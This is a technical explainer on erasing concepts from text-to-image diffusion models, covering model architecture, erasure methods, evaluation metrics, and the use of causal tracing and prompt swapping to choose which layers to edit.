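# Using causal localization to choose which diffusion model layers to edit for concept erasure

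## Text-to-image models, their layers, and what it means to erase a concept

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. The best-known open ones, Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. They train on very large collections of captioned pictures, so they learn to produce things that some people don't want them to reproduce, such as nudity, a living painter's style or a trademarked character. Here, a *concept* is a style, object, person or kind of content that a prompt can name and an image can show. Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, and an *eraser* is a method for doing this.

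Developers have other ways of keeping content out, but these have not worked very well. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4, given a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 2.0, which its developers trained from scratch on filtered data using 150,000 GPU-hours, still produced 417. Filtering the finished images takes far less computation, but anyone who has the code can switch the filter off.

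### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion generates an image from a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh". It follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) and has a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. The denoiser works on a *latent*, a much smaller array that represents the image, instead of on pixels. The decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture.

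The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, its embedding. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. This encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. According to *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), information in the encoder passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector for "house", which comes before "Van Gogh" in the prompt, therefore carries nothing about the painter, but every position after "Gogh", including the padding at the end of the prompt, can carry information about him.

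The denoiser starts from a latent of pure noise, $z_T$. At each step $t$ it receives the current latent $z_t$, the step number and the prompt embeddings $c$, and predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$. The sampler removes some of that noise and passes the cleaner latent back to the denoiser, often several dozen times. The weights are the same at every step, so an edit to one layer affects the whole generation, from the rough layout to the fine detail.

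In Stable Diffusion, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through a series of blocks and then enlarges it. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in it, of several types. Residual blocks mix neighbouring positions by convolution and also take in the step number. Self-attention layers let each position of the image draw on all the others, which helps keep a style consistent across the image. Cross-attention layers let each position use information from the prompt. A feed-forward layer follows the attention layers and transforms each position separately.

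Only cross-attention takes the prompt as direct input, but the prompt also affects the other layers because the latent that reaches them has already passed through cross-attention. These other layers also hold visual knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, one generated from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Self-attention contributed to the car's features in both, while the contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the word was in the prompt.

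### Cross-attention and guidance

Let $h_p$ be the image features at position $p$ and $c_i$ the embedding of token $i$. A cross-attention layer computes a query for the position, and a key and a value for the token:

$$q_p = W_Q h_p, \qquad k_i = W_K c_i, \qquad v_i = W_V c_i$$

It then compares the query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

$$a_{pi} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_p \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_p = \sum_i a_{pi}\, v_i$$

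Here $d$ is the dimension of a key vector, and the softmax makes the weights $a_{pi}$ at each image position $p$ add up to one. A token's key determines how much attention the token gets at each position, and its value determines what it contributes there.

The key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, are the only weights in the U-Net that multiply the prompt embeddings. Suppose someone changes $W_V$ in one layer so that the embedding of "Van Gogh" gives the value that "painting" used to give. That layer now contributes a generic painting style in place of Van Gogh's at every position and denoising step. But each cross-attention layer has its own pair of matrices, and Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that all these layers normally receive the same prompt embedding. The unedited layers therefore still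 supply Van Gogh's style, and whether it survives in the picture depends on how much those layers affect it.

One more step shapes the result. In *classifier-free guidance* the denoiser makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \alpha\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\bigr]$$

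With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values make the image follow the prompt more closely. The bracket is the model's estimate of the direction towards the prompt, which an erasure method can reverse. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues, trains the edited model to shift its prediction for "Van Gogh" from the empty-prompt prediction in the opposite direction. This training uses the painter's name and needs no pictures by him.

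### Diffusion transformers

Newer models replace the U-Net with a transformer. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the transformer behind Stable Diffusion 3, which uses separate weights for text and image but joins the two for attention. The FLUX.1 models from Black Forest Labs share this design. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also predict a velocity, the direction from noise to image along a straight line, whereas older models predict the noise.

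The company did not publish a full technical description of FLUX.1, so Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, worked the design out from the released code. Two text encoders handle the prompt. T5, a language model from Google, supplies one vector per token, and CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt. The token vectors enter the transformer as a text stream next to the image stream. The first blocks are *double-stream* blocks. In these, as *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes, text and image have separate query, key and value matrices, and the block strings the results together before it computes attention:

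$$K = [\,W_K^{\text{text}} h^{\text{text}};\; W_K^{\text{image}} h^{\text{image}}\,], \qquad V = [\,W_V^{\text{text}} h^{\text{text}};\; W_V^{\text{image}} h^{\text{image}}\,]$$

Every text or image token can attend to every other. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) reports 38 *single-stream* blocks after the double-stream blocks. In these single-stream blocks, text and image tokens share one set of weights.

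This makes edits to keys and values less straightforward than in the U-Net. The text stream $h^{\text{text}}$ changes from block to block and takes in information from the image, so the key and value matrices of a later block no longer act on the encoder's original prompt embeddings. In a single-stream block, editing the key matrix changes how the image attends to itself as well as to the text. The model also adds CLIP's summary vector to the embedding of the step number and uses the sum to adjust the scale and gating of the blocks, so this vector can still carry information about the prompt after an edit to the keys and values.

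Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *EraseAnything++* that neither kind of FLUX block contains an explicit cross-attention layer, and report that older erasure methods remove concepts only partly when applied to FLUX. Closed-form methods must therefore edit a substitute for cross-attention, which in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the projection through which the text first enters the transformer, according to Ziv and Sharif (2026) in *Haste Makes Waste?*.

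Most evidence on erasure still comes from the older design. Ziv and Sharif observe that researchers built and tested most erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.x, but newer models have since come out. For example, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), an open-weight model with 5.6 billion parameters, appeared in October 2026. A result about the cross-attention layers of a U-Net may have no counterpart in these newer models.

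### What counts as erased

An eraser should stop the model from producing the target concept and leave everything else unchanged. Either goal is easy to meet alone, since a model that outputs only grey noise never produces Van Gogh's style and an unedited model preserves everything. *Collateral damage* is the loss of quality, or of other concepts, that an erasure causes.

After a concept is erased, the model still has to draw something when a user asks for it. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) have the user name a replacement, usually a broader category. For example, "cat" replaces "Grumpy Cat", and "painting" replaces "Van Gogh painting". They test for damage to closely related concepts, such as other breeds of cat, where it is most likely. Many evaluations use less related prompts, taken from the captions in COCO, a standard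 collection of everyday photographs. A good result on COCO captions does not rule out that erasing Van Gogh's style also erased Monet's.

People judged the images in the ESD paper, but most studies generate thousands of images and rely on automatic measures. The most common is the *CLIP score*, which passes the image and a text through CLIP's two encoders and measures how closely the resulting vectors align. A low score on the target should mean the concept was removed, and a high score on other prompts should mean they were preserved. But because the score covers the whole text, a plain photograph of a house still matches much of "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and no particular value marks the point at which the style has gone. A badly damaged model also scores low. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) erased 1,000 artists from one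 model, and its score on COCO captions fell from 31.32 to 16.79. Almost any target would seem to have been erased from a model in that state. Kumari and colleagues therefore add a *CLIP accuracy*, which records whether each image lies closer to the target's name or to the replacement's.

An image classifier can help test whether an object has been erased. In the same paper on unified editing, Gandikota and colleagues erased classes such as "French horn", generated 500 images per class and recorded how often the classifier's top prediction matched the class in the prompt. This is easier to interpret than a CLIP score, but it works only for things the classifier has labels for, and these rarely include living painters. A wrong prediction is also weak evidence that the object is gone, because a misshapen horn that the classifier labels a trombone counts as erased.

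Nudity detectors such as NudeNet draw boxes around body parts and give each a confidence score, so the result depends on the experimenter's cut-off. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), the nudity rate of a single erased model ranges from 0.68 to 10.25 across four thresholds. Rates from papers that use different cut-offs are therefore not comparable. The number of images generated per prompt matters too. Ziv and Sharif also generate five images per prompt and count the prompt as unsafe if any image fails, which is closer to what a persistent user would do.

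*FID* (Fréchet inception distance) measures general image quality. It extracts features from two large sets of images, typically real photographs and generated ones, and compares the mean and spread of those features. A lower score is better. Because FID compares whole sets, it may not reflect changes to individual pictures. After erasing 100 artists, Gandikota and colleagues found an FID of 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49. But LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, rose from 0.05 after one erasure to 0.30 after 100 for pictures generated from the same prompt and starting noise. FID also doesn't measure whether an image fits its prompt. Partly for this reason, Ziv and Sharif prefer HPSv2, a score that takes the prompt into account and is trained on human preferences.

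### The usual choices of layers

Most concept erasure methods edit the same part of the model for every concept. Their designers choose that part by reasoning about the architecture rather than by searching for the right layers.

One common choice is to edit only the cross-attention layers. ESD-x, a variant of ESD, does this, and its designers recommend it for named styles. The model loses Van Gogh's style when the prompt mentions him but mostly keeps the styles of other painters. A narrower version changes only the key and value matrices and leaves the image side of the layer unchanged. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) had already trained just these matrices to add a concept from as few as four pictures. Concept Ablation, by Kumari and colleagues, fine-tunes them to remove one. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes them without training, using a closed-form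 edit, which computes the weight change directly from a formula.

ESD-u instead trains everything in the U-Net except cross-attention. The argument for this is that a model can produce nudity from a prompt that never mentions it, so breaking the link between the word and the image is not enough. When it erases Van Gogh's style, however, ESD-u also removes aspects of that style from many other artists' work.

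Another option is to edit the text encoder instead of the denoiser. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) updates attention matrices in the last of the encoder's 12 blocks. This changes the text embeddings, which affect every cross-attention layer. In early Stable Diffusion, anyone with the model weights can easily undo the edit by restoring the original CLIP encoder, which is public and still works with the denoiser.

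These fixed choices remain standard. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) still uses ESD-x, Concept Ablation and UCE on cross-attention weights as its baselines. Fixed choices also take less work, because nobody has to study the model before editing it. Localization first scores the layers for a given concept, for example by testing which single layer brings the concept back after a corrupted prompt has removed it. The eraser then edits only the layers with the best scores. This extra work is worthwhile only if editing those layers removes the concept more cleanly or causes less collateral damage than editing a fixed choice of layers.

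## Causal tracing: which layer brings a concept back

Causal tracing removes a concept from a generated image by corrupting the words that name it in the prompt, then restores one layer's activations from the run with the intact prompt. If the concept comes back, the layer is considered *causal* for it. Basu and colleagues ran this test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023. They took the procedure from research on language models. Its central quantity, the indirect effect, originally comes from causal inference.

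### The indirect effect

Suppose a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the *mediator*. Judea Pearl described this example in 2001 in his work on causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the two effects.

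*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied the method to language models, with a neuron or an attention head in place of the aspirin. For example, after the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this change is the total effect of the word. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man", and recorded how far the ratio moved. For the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". An experimenter can rerun the same prompt with any part of the network altered, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

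### Tracing a fact through a language model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned this into the procedure that later work calls causal tracing. They wanted to know which parts of a model matter when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and compared three runs. The clean run processes the sentence normally while the experimenters store every activation. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. The restored run has the same noise, but at one token and one layer the experimenters put back the stored clean activation $h$ and let the model compute the rest from there. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it recovers for the correct answer $o$:

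$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

For 1,000 factual statements that the model GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the correct word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

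The result depends on the noise. Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, because weaker noise hardly changed the answer and left little to restore. Some later experiments don't use noise. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model with a different architecture, corrupts a sentence about Michael Jordan by replacing his name with Pelé's.

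It also depends on what exactly the experimenter restores. A transformer keeps a running state for each token, to which every attention layer adds a contribution $a$ and every feed-forward layer a contribution $m$:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Restoring $h^{(l)}$ brings back everything the model has accumulated at that token up to layer $l$. Restoring $a^{(l)}$ or $m^{(l)}$ brings back only what one layer adds. Meng and colleagues found that this generally had a negligible effect, so when they tested attention and feed-forward layers separately, they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. In these tests, the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered most at the last subject token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also restores a window of neighbouring layers for the same reason.

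### Tracing a concept through Stable Diffusion

An image model needs a few changes to this procedure, because it runs its denoiser many times and produces a picture instead of a word. Take the caption "airplane in the style of Van Gogh". In the clean run, Stable Diffusion draws the picture as usual, with classifier-free guidance. In the corrupted run, Basu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", and the picture no longer fits the caption. In the restored run they keep the noise but overwrite the output of one U-Net layer, $a_i$, with its output from the clean model:

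$$\epsilon_\theta^{\text{corr}}[a_i] \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_\theta[a_i]$$

They restore the layer at every denoising step. The other layers still compute from the damaged prompt and from the restored layer's output. After the last step, the decoder produces a picture that either shows Van Gogh's style again or doesn't. Each picture tests one layer for one caption, so tracing all 70 layers of the U-Net takes 70 pictures per caption.

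A language model assigns the word "Seattle" a probability, but an image model has no comparable number for Van Gogh's style. Basu and colleagues use the CLIP score between the picture and the original caption $c$ instead:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a_i) = \mathrm{CLIP}\bigl(x^{\text{restored}}(a_i),\, c\bigr) - \mathrm{CLIP}\bigl(x^{\text{corrupted}},\, c\bigr)$$

The corrupted picture for a given caption is the same whichever layer they restore afterwards. Subtracting its score lowers every layer's result by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so they drop the second term and rank the layers by the CLIP score of the restored picture alone. (An early version of the paper took the absolute value of the difference, which would also reward a layer that pushed the picture further from the caption. The published version uses the signed difference.)

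This shortcut ranks layers but has no natural scale. The 2026 study of masked diffusion language models divides the recovered probability by the total amount lost, so 0% means no recovery and 100% means full recovery. A CLIP score of 0.27 can't be read this way, so researchers have to decide how high a score must be before a layer counts as causal. Basu and colleagues found this difficult because restored pictures that matched the caption scored only slightly higher than those that did not.

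The researchers chose the cut-off with a small human study. For each kind of content, they took ten captions and had people mark whether each restored picture was faithful to its caption. They kept the layers that passed on all ten captions, averaged each layer's CLIP score over the ten, and used the lowest average as the cut-off. For example, if three layers passed with averages of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.27, the cut-off would be 0.27. They then applied it automatically to a much larger set of captions. The scores are so close together that a slightly different cut-off could add or remove layers, and ten captions is a small sample for choosing one. The ranking of layers is therefore more reliable than the exact line between causal and non-causal ones.

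### The captions

Basu and colleagues built the larger set from templates. For objects, they combined 24 everyday things with seven places, as in "a photo of a vase in a room", to make 168 captions (161 of them different, because the list contains "tv" twice). For style, they combined the 80 object names from COCO with six artists and the baroque to make 560 captions. Another 560 pair the same 80 objects with seven colours, and 56 show one of 14 animals eating, running, sitting or sprinting. They also wrote captions about viewpoint and the number of objects, but mostly set these aside because the unedited model often got such pictures wrong, and tracing can only find what brings a concept back if the model could draw it to begin with.

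The study's design limits how far its results can guide concept erasure. Basu and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each kind of content and reported causal layers for style or objects in general, not separately for Van Gogh and Monet. The objects were also generic, such as forks and laptops, whereas people usually want to erase a particular character, person or kind of content.

Averages can hide differences between individual names, as Meng and colleagues saw in language models. The last word of a subject was usually decisive, but for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi Electric" it was the first. Someone erasing one artist would have to trace that artist separately to know whether the average applies.

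### Causal layers in the U-Net

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the causal layers were spread across the U-Net and differed by kind of content. They were denser in the up-blocks, which enlarge the latent, than in the down-blocks, which shrink it, or the mid-block between them. The up-blocks also contain 39 of the network's 70 layers. The table gives an example of a causal and a non-causal layer for each kind of content.

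| Content | Captions | Restoring this layer brought it back | Restoring this layer usually did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 168 | second residual block of the second down-block | first cross-attention layer |
| Style | 560 | first self-attention layer | second cross-attention layer of the third down-block |
| Colour | 560 | a feed-forward layer in the second down-block | feed-forward layer of the mid-block |
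| Action | 56 | cross-attention layer of the mid-block | second cross-attention layer of the third down-block |

The first self-attention layer was causal only for style. The mid-block cross-attention layer was causal for action, but the other cross-attention layers mostly were not causal. This surprised Basu and colleagues, since the prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention and most erasure methods edit those layers. They concluded that the U-Net stores much of its visual knowledge in residual blocks and self-attention layers.

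However, the test is harder for a cross-attention layer to pass than for some of the others, because the U-Net has 16 cross-attention layers. When one layer's clean output is restored, the other 15 still use the damaged embedding and may move the image away from the concept. If all 16 contribute to producing the concept, each can look unimportant on its own. Meng and colleagues had the same problem with single attention layers in language models and restored ten at once, while Basu and colleagues restored one at a time.

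Residual blocks may score higher than attention layers partly because restoring them copies more of the clean run. A residual block outputs its input plus a correction, so copying its clean output also copies what earlier layers passed into it. An attention layer outputs only what it adds to the running state.

Another experiment by Basu and colleagues fits this reading. They restored the residual block that the table lists for objects, but this time replaced the whole caption embedding with noise in every later cross-attention layer. The right objects still appeared in their example pictures, so the block's activations already contained enough information about the object for the rest of the network to complete it.

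The style result raises a similar question because the first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so the prompt has not yet reached that layer within a single denoising step. If both runs start from the same noise, the layer's output at the first step is the same for the clean and damaged captions, and restoring it changes nothing. Restoring the layer can only matter at later steps, when the clean run's latent already shows signs of Van Gogh's style. Doing so then copies some of that partly denoised image into the corrupted run. This is good evidence that style passes through the layer, but weaker evidence that its weights store the model's knowledge of Van Gogh.

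### One causal state in the text encoder

Basu and colleagues traced the text encoder in the same way. They added noise to the subject's word embedding, restored one of the encoder's 24 layers at one token, and gave the resulting prompt embeddings to an unaltered U-Net. This time, only restoring the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh") brought the pictures back, and it worked for objects, style, colour and action. Restoring any other layer left the pictures unfaithful to their captions.

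They called this remarkable, because in GPT models the middle feed-forward layers had stood out, and they built a closed-form edit called Diff-QuickFix on it. But a strong effect in the very first layer of a network is also what one would expect if the experiment had more or less undone its own damage. How close it comes to that can be worked out from the running state. Let $e$ be the clean embedding of the last subject token, $\varepsilon$ the noise on it, $a$ the clean output of the first self-attention layer at that token and $a^*$ its corrupted output. After this layer the running state is

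$$\text{clean: } e + a \qquad \text{corrupted: } e + \varepsilon + a^* \qquad \text{restored: } e + \varepsilon + a$$

The restored state still contains the noise $\varepsilon$, because the residual path carries the corrupted embedding past the attention layer. The subject's other tokens, such as "Van", also remain noisy. The later layers can therefore recover the concept from a partly noisy state, not just from the original input, which makes the result informative. If $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $a$, though, the restored state is almost clean.

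The layer's early position also helps. The attention output $a$ at "Gogh" is a mixture computed from the clean embeddings of "Van", "Gogh" and the words before them, so it can carry the painter's full name. The rest of the first block and the eleven blocks after it can then process this output and pass it on to later tokens. A layer near the end has far fewer blocks after it, and by then the noise has already spread to the tokens that follow.

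Language models show similar early effects. Vig and colleagues found that the individual neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues saw a strong effect of the first attention layers at the last subject token, and suggested that attention might play a larger part in storing facts in these models. A later paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), instead interprets the effect in GPT-J as a sign that the early attention layers probably recognise a name split over several tokens and join it together, and that the model recalls facts about the subject elsewhere.

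Part of the contrast with GPT also comes from the method. Meng and colleagues found the prominent role of the middle feed-forward layers when they restored ten layers together, while Basu and colleagues restored single layers in an encoder with only 12 blocks. Restoring one layer at a time could easily miss knowledge shared among several of CLIP's feed-forward layers.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether an early layer matters in itself or only because later layers use its output. They restored a clean state but held the feed-forward layers at that token to their corrupted outputs. The effect of the lowest layers then disappeared, which means that those layers had mattered because later feed-forward layers used their output. The same experiment on the CLIP encoder would show whether its first self-attention layer does more than combine the tokens of a name. Until that is tested, it seems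 more likely that the layer only combines them. It would still be a convenient place for an edit, since all of the encoder's later processing of the name depends on it, but that would not mean that the layer contains what the model has learned about Van Gogh's paintings.

### What happened on later models

These results come from the early Stable Diffusion models, and only some of them held on later ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a larger CLIP text encoder than version 1.4, with 46 layers instead of 24, but the causal layer was again the first self-attention layer at the last subject token.

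In their 2024 paper, Basu and colleagues extended tracing to SD-XL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, and to DeepFloyd, an open model from a different family. They found that tracing fails to pinpoint localized knowledge in these newer models, which makes it harder to choose a layer to edit.

The text encoders may explain part of this. SD-XL combines the outputs of two encoders, so restoring activations in one still leaves the U-Net with a damaged version of the concept from the other. DeepFloyd uses T5, in which every token can attend to every other. Unlike in CLIP, information about "Van Gogh" doesn't have to collect at "Gogh" before it reaches the rest of the prompt, so restoring that one position may achieve little.

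None of the four models is a diffusion transformer, so the tracing results are not direct evidence about FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. The difficulty with SD-XL and DeepFloyd also reflects a general limitation of causal tracing. The indirect effect shows whether one layer can bring a concept back while the rest of the model works from a damaged prompt. If several layers each supply part of the concept, all of them may score low, even though removing their contributions together would make it disappear. Because erasure depends on the effect of removal, Basu and colleagues turned to direct effects, which they measure by changing the prompt for a few layers of an otherwise intact model. The results led them back to the cross-attention layers that tracing had mostly ruled out.

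## Prompt swapping: which layers control a concept

Prompt swapping gives a few layers a prompt that omits a concept, while the rest of the model works normally. For example, most of the U-Net's cross-attention layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while a chosen few receive "a painting of a house". If Van Gogh's style disappears from the picture, those few layers control it. In 2024, Basu and colleagues built a search algorithm called LocoGen on this test. Earlier, causal tracing had found only sparse causal layers in the U-Net of SD-XL and none in DeepFloyd's, and no localization in either model's text encoder.

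### Direct and indirect effects

Write $T$ for the original prompt, $T'$ for the neutral one, and $c$ and $c'$ for their embeddings. Let $x(S)$ be the picture that results when the cross-attention layers in a set $S$ receive $c'$ and all the others receive $c$. The *direct effect* of $S$ is the drop in CLIP score that the swap causes:

$$\mathrm{DE}(S) = \mathrm{CLIP}\bigl(x(\varnothing),\, T\bigr) - \mathrm{CLIP}\bigl(x(S),\, T\bigr)$$

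Here $x(\varnothing)$ is the picture generated with no layer swapped. In a swapped layer, the keys and values become $W_K c'_i$ and $W_V c'_i$, while the queries still come from the image.

"Direct effect" is a slightly loose term here. In Pearl's mediation analysis, a direct effect is the effect of changing the cause while holding the mediator fixed. Prompt swapping holds fixed only the prompt given to the other layers. The layers after $S$ still process an altered image, and the next denoising step starts from an altered latent, so the direct effect includes everything that follows from giving $S$ a different prompt.

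Causal tracing measures the indirect effect with the reverse experiment, in which one layer behaves normally and the rest of the model works from a damaged prompt. The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose that only two layers, A and B, have anything to do with Van Gogh's style:

| How A and B produce the style | Tracing: A works normally, B has the damaged prompt | Prompt swapping: A has the neutral prompt, B works normally |
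|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | The style returns, so A looks important | The style stays, so A looks unimportant |
| Both layers are needed | The style does not return, so A looks unimportant | The style disappears, so A looks important |

Erasing the style from layer A alone resembles swapping the prompt at A, because layer B keeps working normally in both cases. If either layer can produce the style by itself, the erasure fails because B still produces it. Prompt swapping would predict this failure, but tracing would not.

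Tracing and prompt swapping also test different layers. Tracing can restore any layer in the network, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it mostly picked out residual blocks and self-attention. Prompt swapping can only test layers that take the prompt as input, so in a U-Net it always selects cross-attention layers. LocoGen's finding that a cross-attention layer controls style therefore does not contradict the earlier result that style passes through the first self-attention layer, which LocoGen did not test.

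The result also depends on the neutral prompt. With "a painting of a house", the swap tests which layers make the picture a Van Gogh rather than just any painting. With "a photo of a house", it would also identify layers that separate paintings from photographs, and editing those might damage the model's rendering of every painter's style.

### How LocoGen searches

LocoGen looks for a window of $m$ adjacent layers among the model's $M$ cross-attention layers. It works as follows:

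1. Collect $N$ prompts that contain the concept or kind of content, and write a neutral version of each.
2. Give the neutral embedding to layers 1 to $m$ and the original embedding to all the others, and generate a picture for each of the $N$ pairs.
3. Average the CLIP scores between these pictures and their original prompts.
4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat until it reaches the last layer.
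5. Return the window with the lowest average.

In symbols, the first layer of the winning window is

$$j^* = \arg\min_{1 \le j \le M-m+1} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{CLIP}\bigl(x_n(\{j, \dots, j+m-1\}),\, T_n\bigr)$$

The ordinary pictures are the same for every window, so the window with the lowest score also has the largest direct effect. For facts such as "the British monarch", the second prompt contains the updated fact, and LocoGen instead keeps the window whose pictures best match that prompt.

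Only sets of adjacent layers are practical to search. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, which gives 14 windows of three adjacent layers but 560 ways to choose any three. SD-XL has 70, which gives 66 windows of five adjacent layers but 12,103,014 ways to choose any five. With 50 prompt pairs, searching SD-XL would require generating 3,300 images for the windows or about 605 million for all combinations of five.

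Because of this shortcut, LocoGen can't locate a concept that two distant parts of the network control together. It can return only one of the parts, if swapping that part lowers the score, or a window between them that happens to score slightly lower than the rest.

The search also always selects a window, because one will have the lowest average even if the concept is spread evenly over the whole network and no swap affects it much. The size of the drop therefore matters as much as the position of the window. A low score can also have other causes, because the CLIP score measures how well the image matches the whole prompt. A swap that removes the house along with the style scores lower than one that removes only the style. The simplest way to rule this out is to look at the images.

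### Located layers in the U-Net models

The table lists the layers where Basu and colleagues intervened in their examples, along with the paper's different result for objects in SD-XL. All four models are open U-Net models. OpenJourney is Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures from the image generator Midjourney.

| Model | Style (Van Gogh, Monet) | Object (R2D2) | Office-holder (British monarch, US president) |
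|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 in the paper, 45 on its poster | 45 |

The match between OpenJourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5 is weak confirmation, since OpenJourney is a fine-tuned version of that model. It suggests that fine-tuning on a large set of new pictures does not necessarily change which layers control a concept. The agreement on style between versions 1.5 and 2.1 is stronger evidence because the developers trained version 2.1 separately and with a different text encoder, although the two U-Nets have the same arrangement of cross-attention layers.

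The last column covers facts, meaning which person the model draws for a title such as "president". Erasing a celebrity is a different problem, because the prompt names the person and the model has to reproduce a particular face. The layers that link "president" to one politician may not be the ones that draw that politician's features.

In DeepFloyd, the fifth model, the layers that control a concept vary with the prompt. The published examples, two prompts about painters and two about office-holders, use layers 6, 12 and 16. The T5 text encoder may be why causal tracing failed in DeepFloyd, but it is a less convincing explanation here because prompt swapping replaces all the token embeddings at once. Several windows of layers may instead have similar effects, with small differences between prompts determining which effect is strongest. Either way, an erasure method would have to localize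 each concept separately, and perhaps check several prompts for each.

Replacing all the embeddings may also explain why the method works on SD-XL, which has two text encoders. Prompt swapping happens after the encoders' outputs are combined, so it changes both.

Basu and colleagues also asked people to rate the pictures from 1 to 5. They report a success rate of 92.58%, but this counts every rating above 1. Only 37.5% of the style ratings were 4 or 5. The study supports the claim that the located layers affect style, but gives much less support to the claim that they alone control it, because people still saw some of the painter's style in many of the pictures. An erasure that left this much of the style would look like a partial failure.

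### Where layers 8, 15 and 45 are

The numbers in the table are ambiguous because the paper's appendix lists key and value matrices separately, and each cross-attention layer has one of each. In SD-XL, "45" could mean the 45th layer, which is in an up-block, or the 45th matrix, which belongs to the 23rd layer, in a down-block.

Other experiments on SD-XL can help decide between the two readings. *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024) learns the content and the style of a single picture separately. It uses *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to each weight matrix, and it first has to find which layers control content and which control style. Of SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers, 60 form six groups of ten. The experimenters swapped the prompt in one group at a time, using 400 pairs of prompts. The second and fourth groups controlled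 content, and the fifth controlled colour, which stood in for style.

In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) added a concept instead of removing one. They used IP-Adapter, which gives each cross-attention layer a second set of keys and values computed from a reference picture. They found that one group of layers took up the picture's colour, material and atmosphere, and another its structure and composition. Feeding the picture to only the first group was usually enough to transfer the style.

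The next table numbers whole layers from 1, in the order the image passes through them. The first column uses the names from Diffusers, a widely used code library for these models.

| Part of SD-XL's U-Net | Cross-attention layers | B-LoRA test | InstantStyle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `down_blocks.1` | 1–4 | not among the six groups | – |
| `down_blocks.2.attentions.0` | 5–14 | – | – |
| `down_blocks.2.attentions.1` | 15–24 | content | spatial layout |
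| `mid_block` | 25–34 | – | – |
| `up_blocks.0.attentions.0` | 35–44 | content | – |
| `up_blocks.0.attentions.1` | 45–54 | colour | style |
| `up_blocks.0.attentions.2` | 55–64 | – | – |
| `up_blocks.1` | 65–70 | not among the six groups | – |

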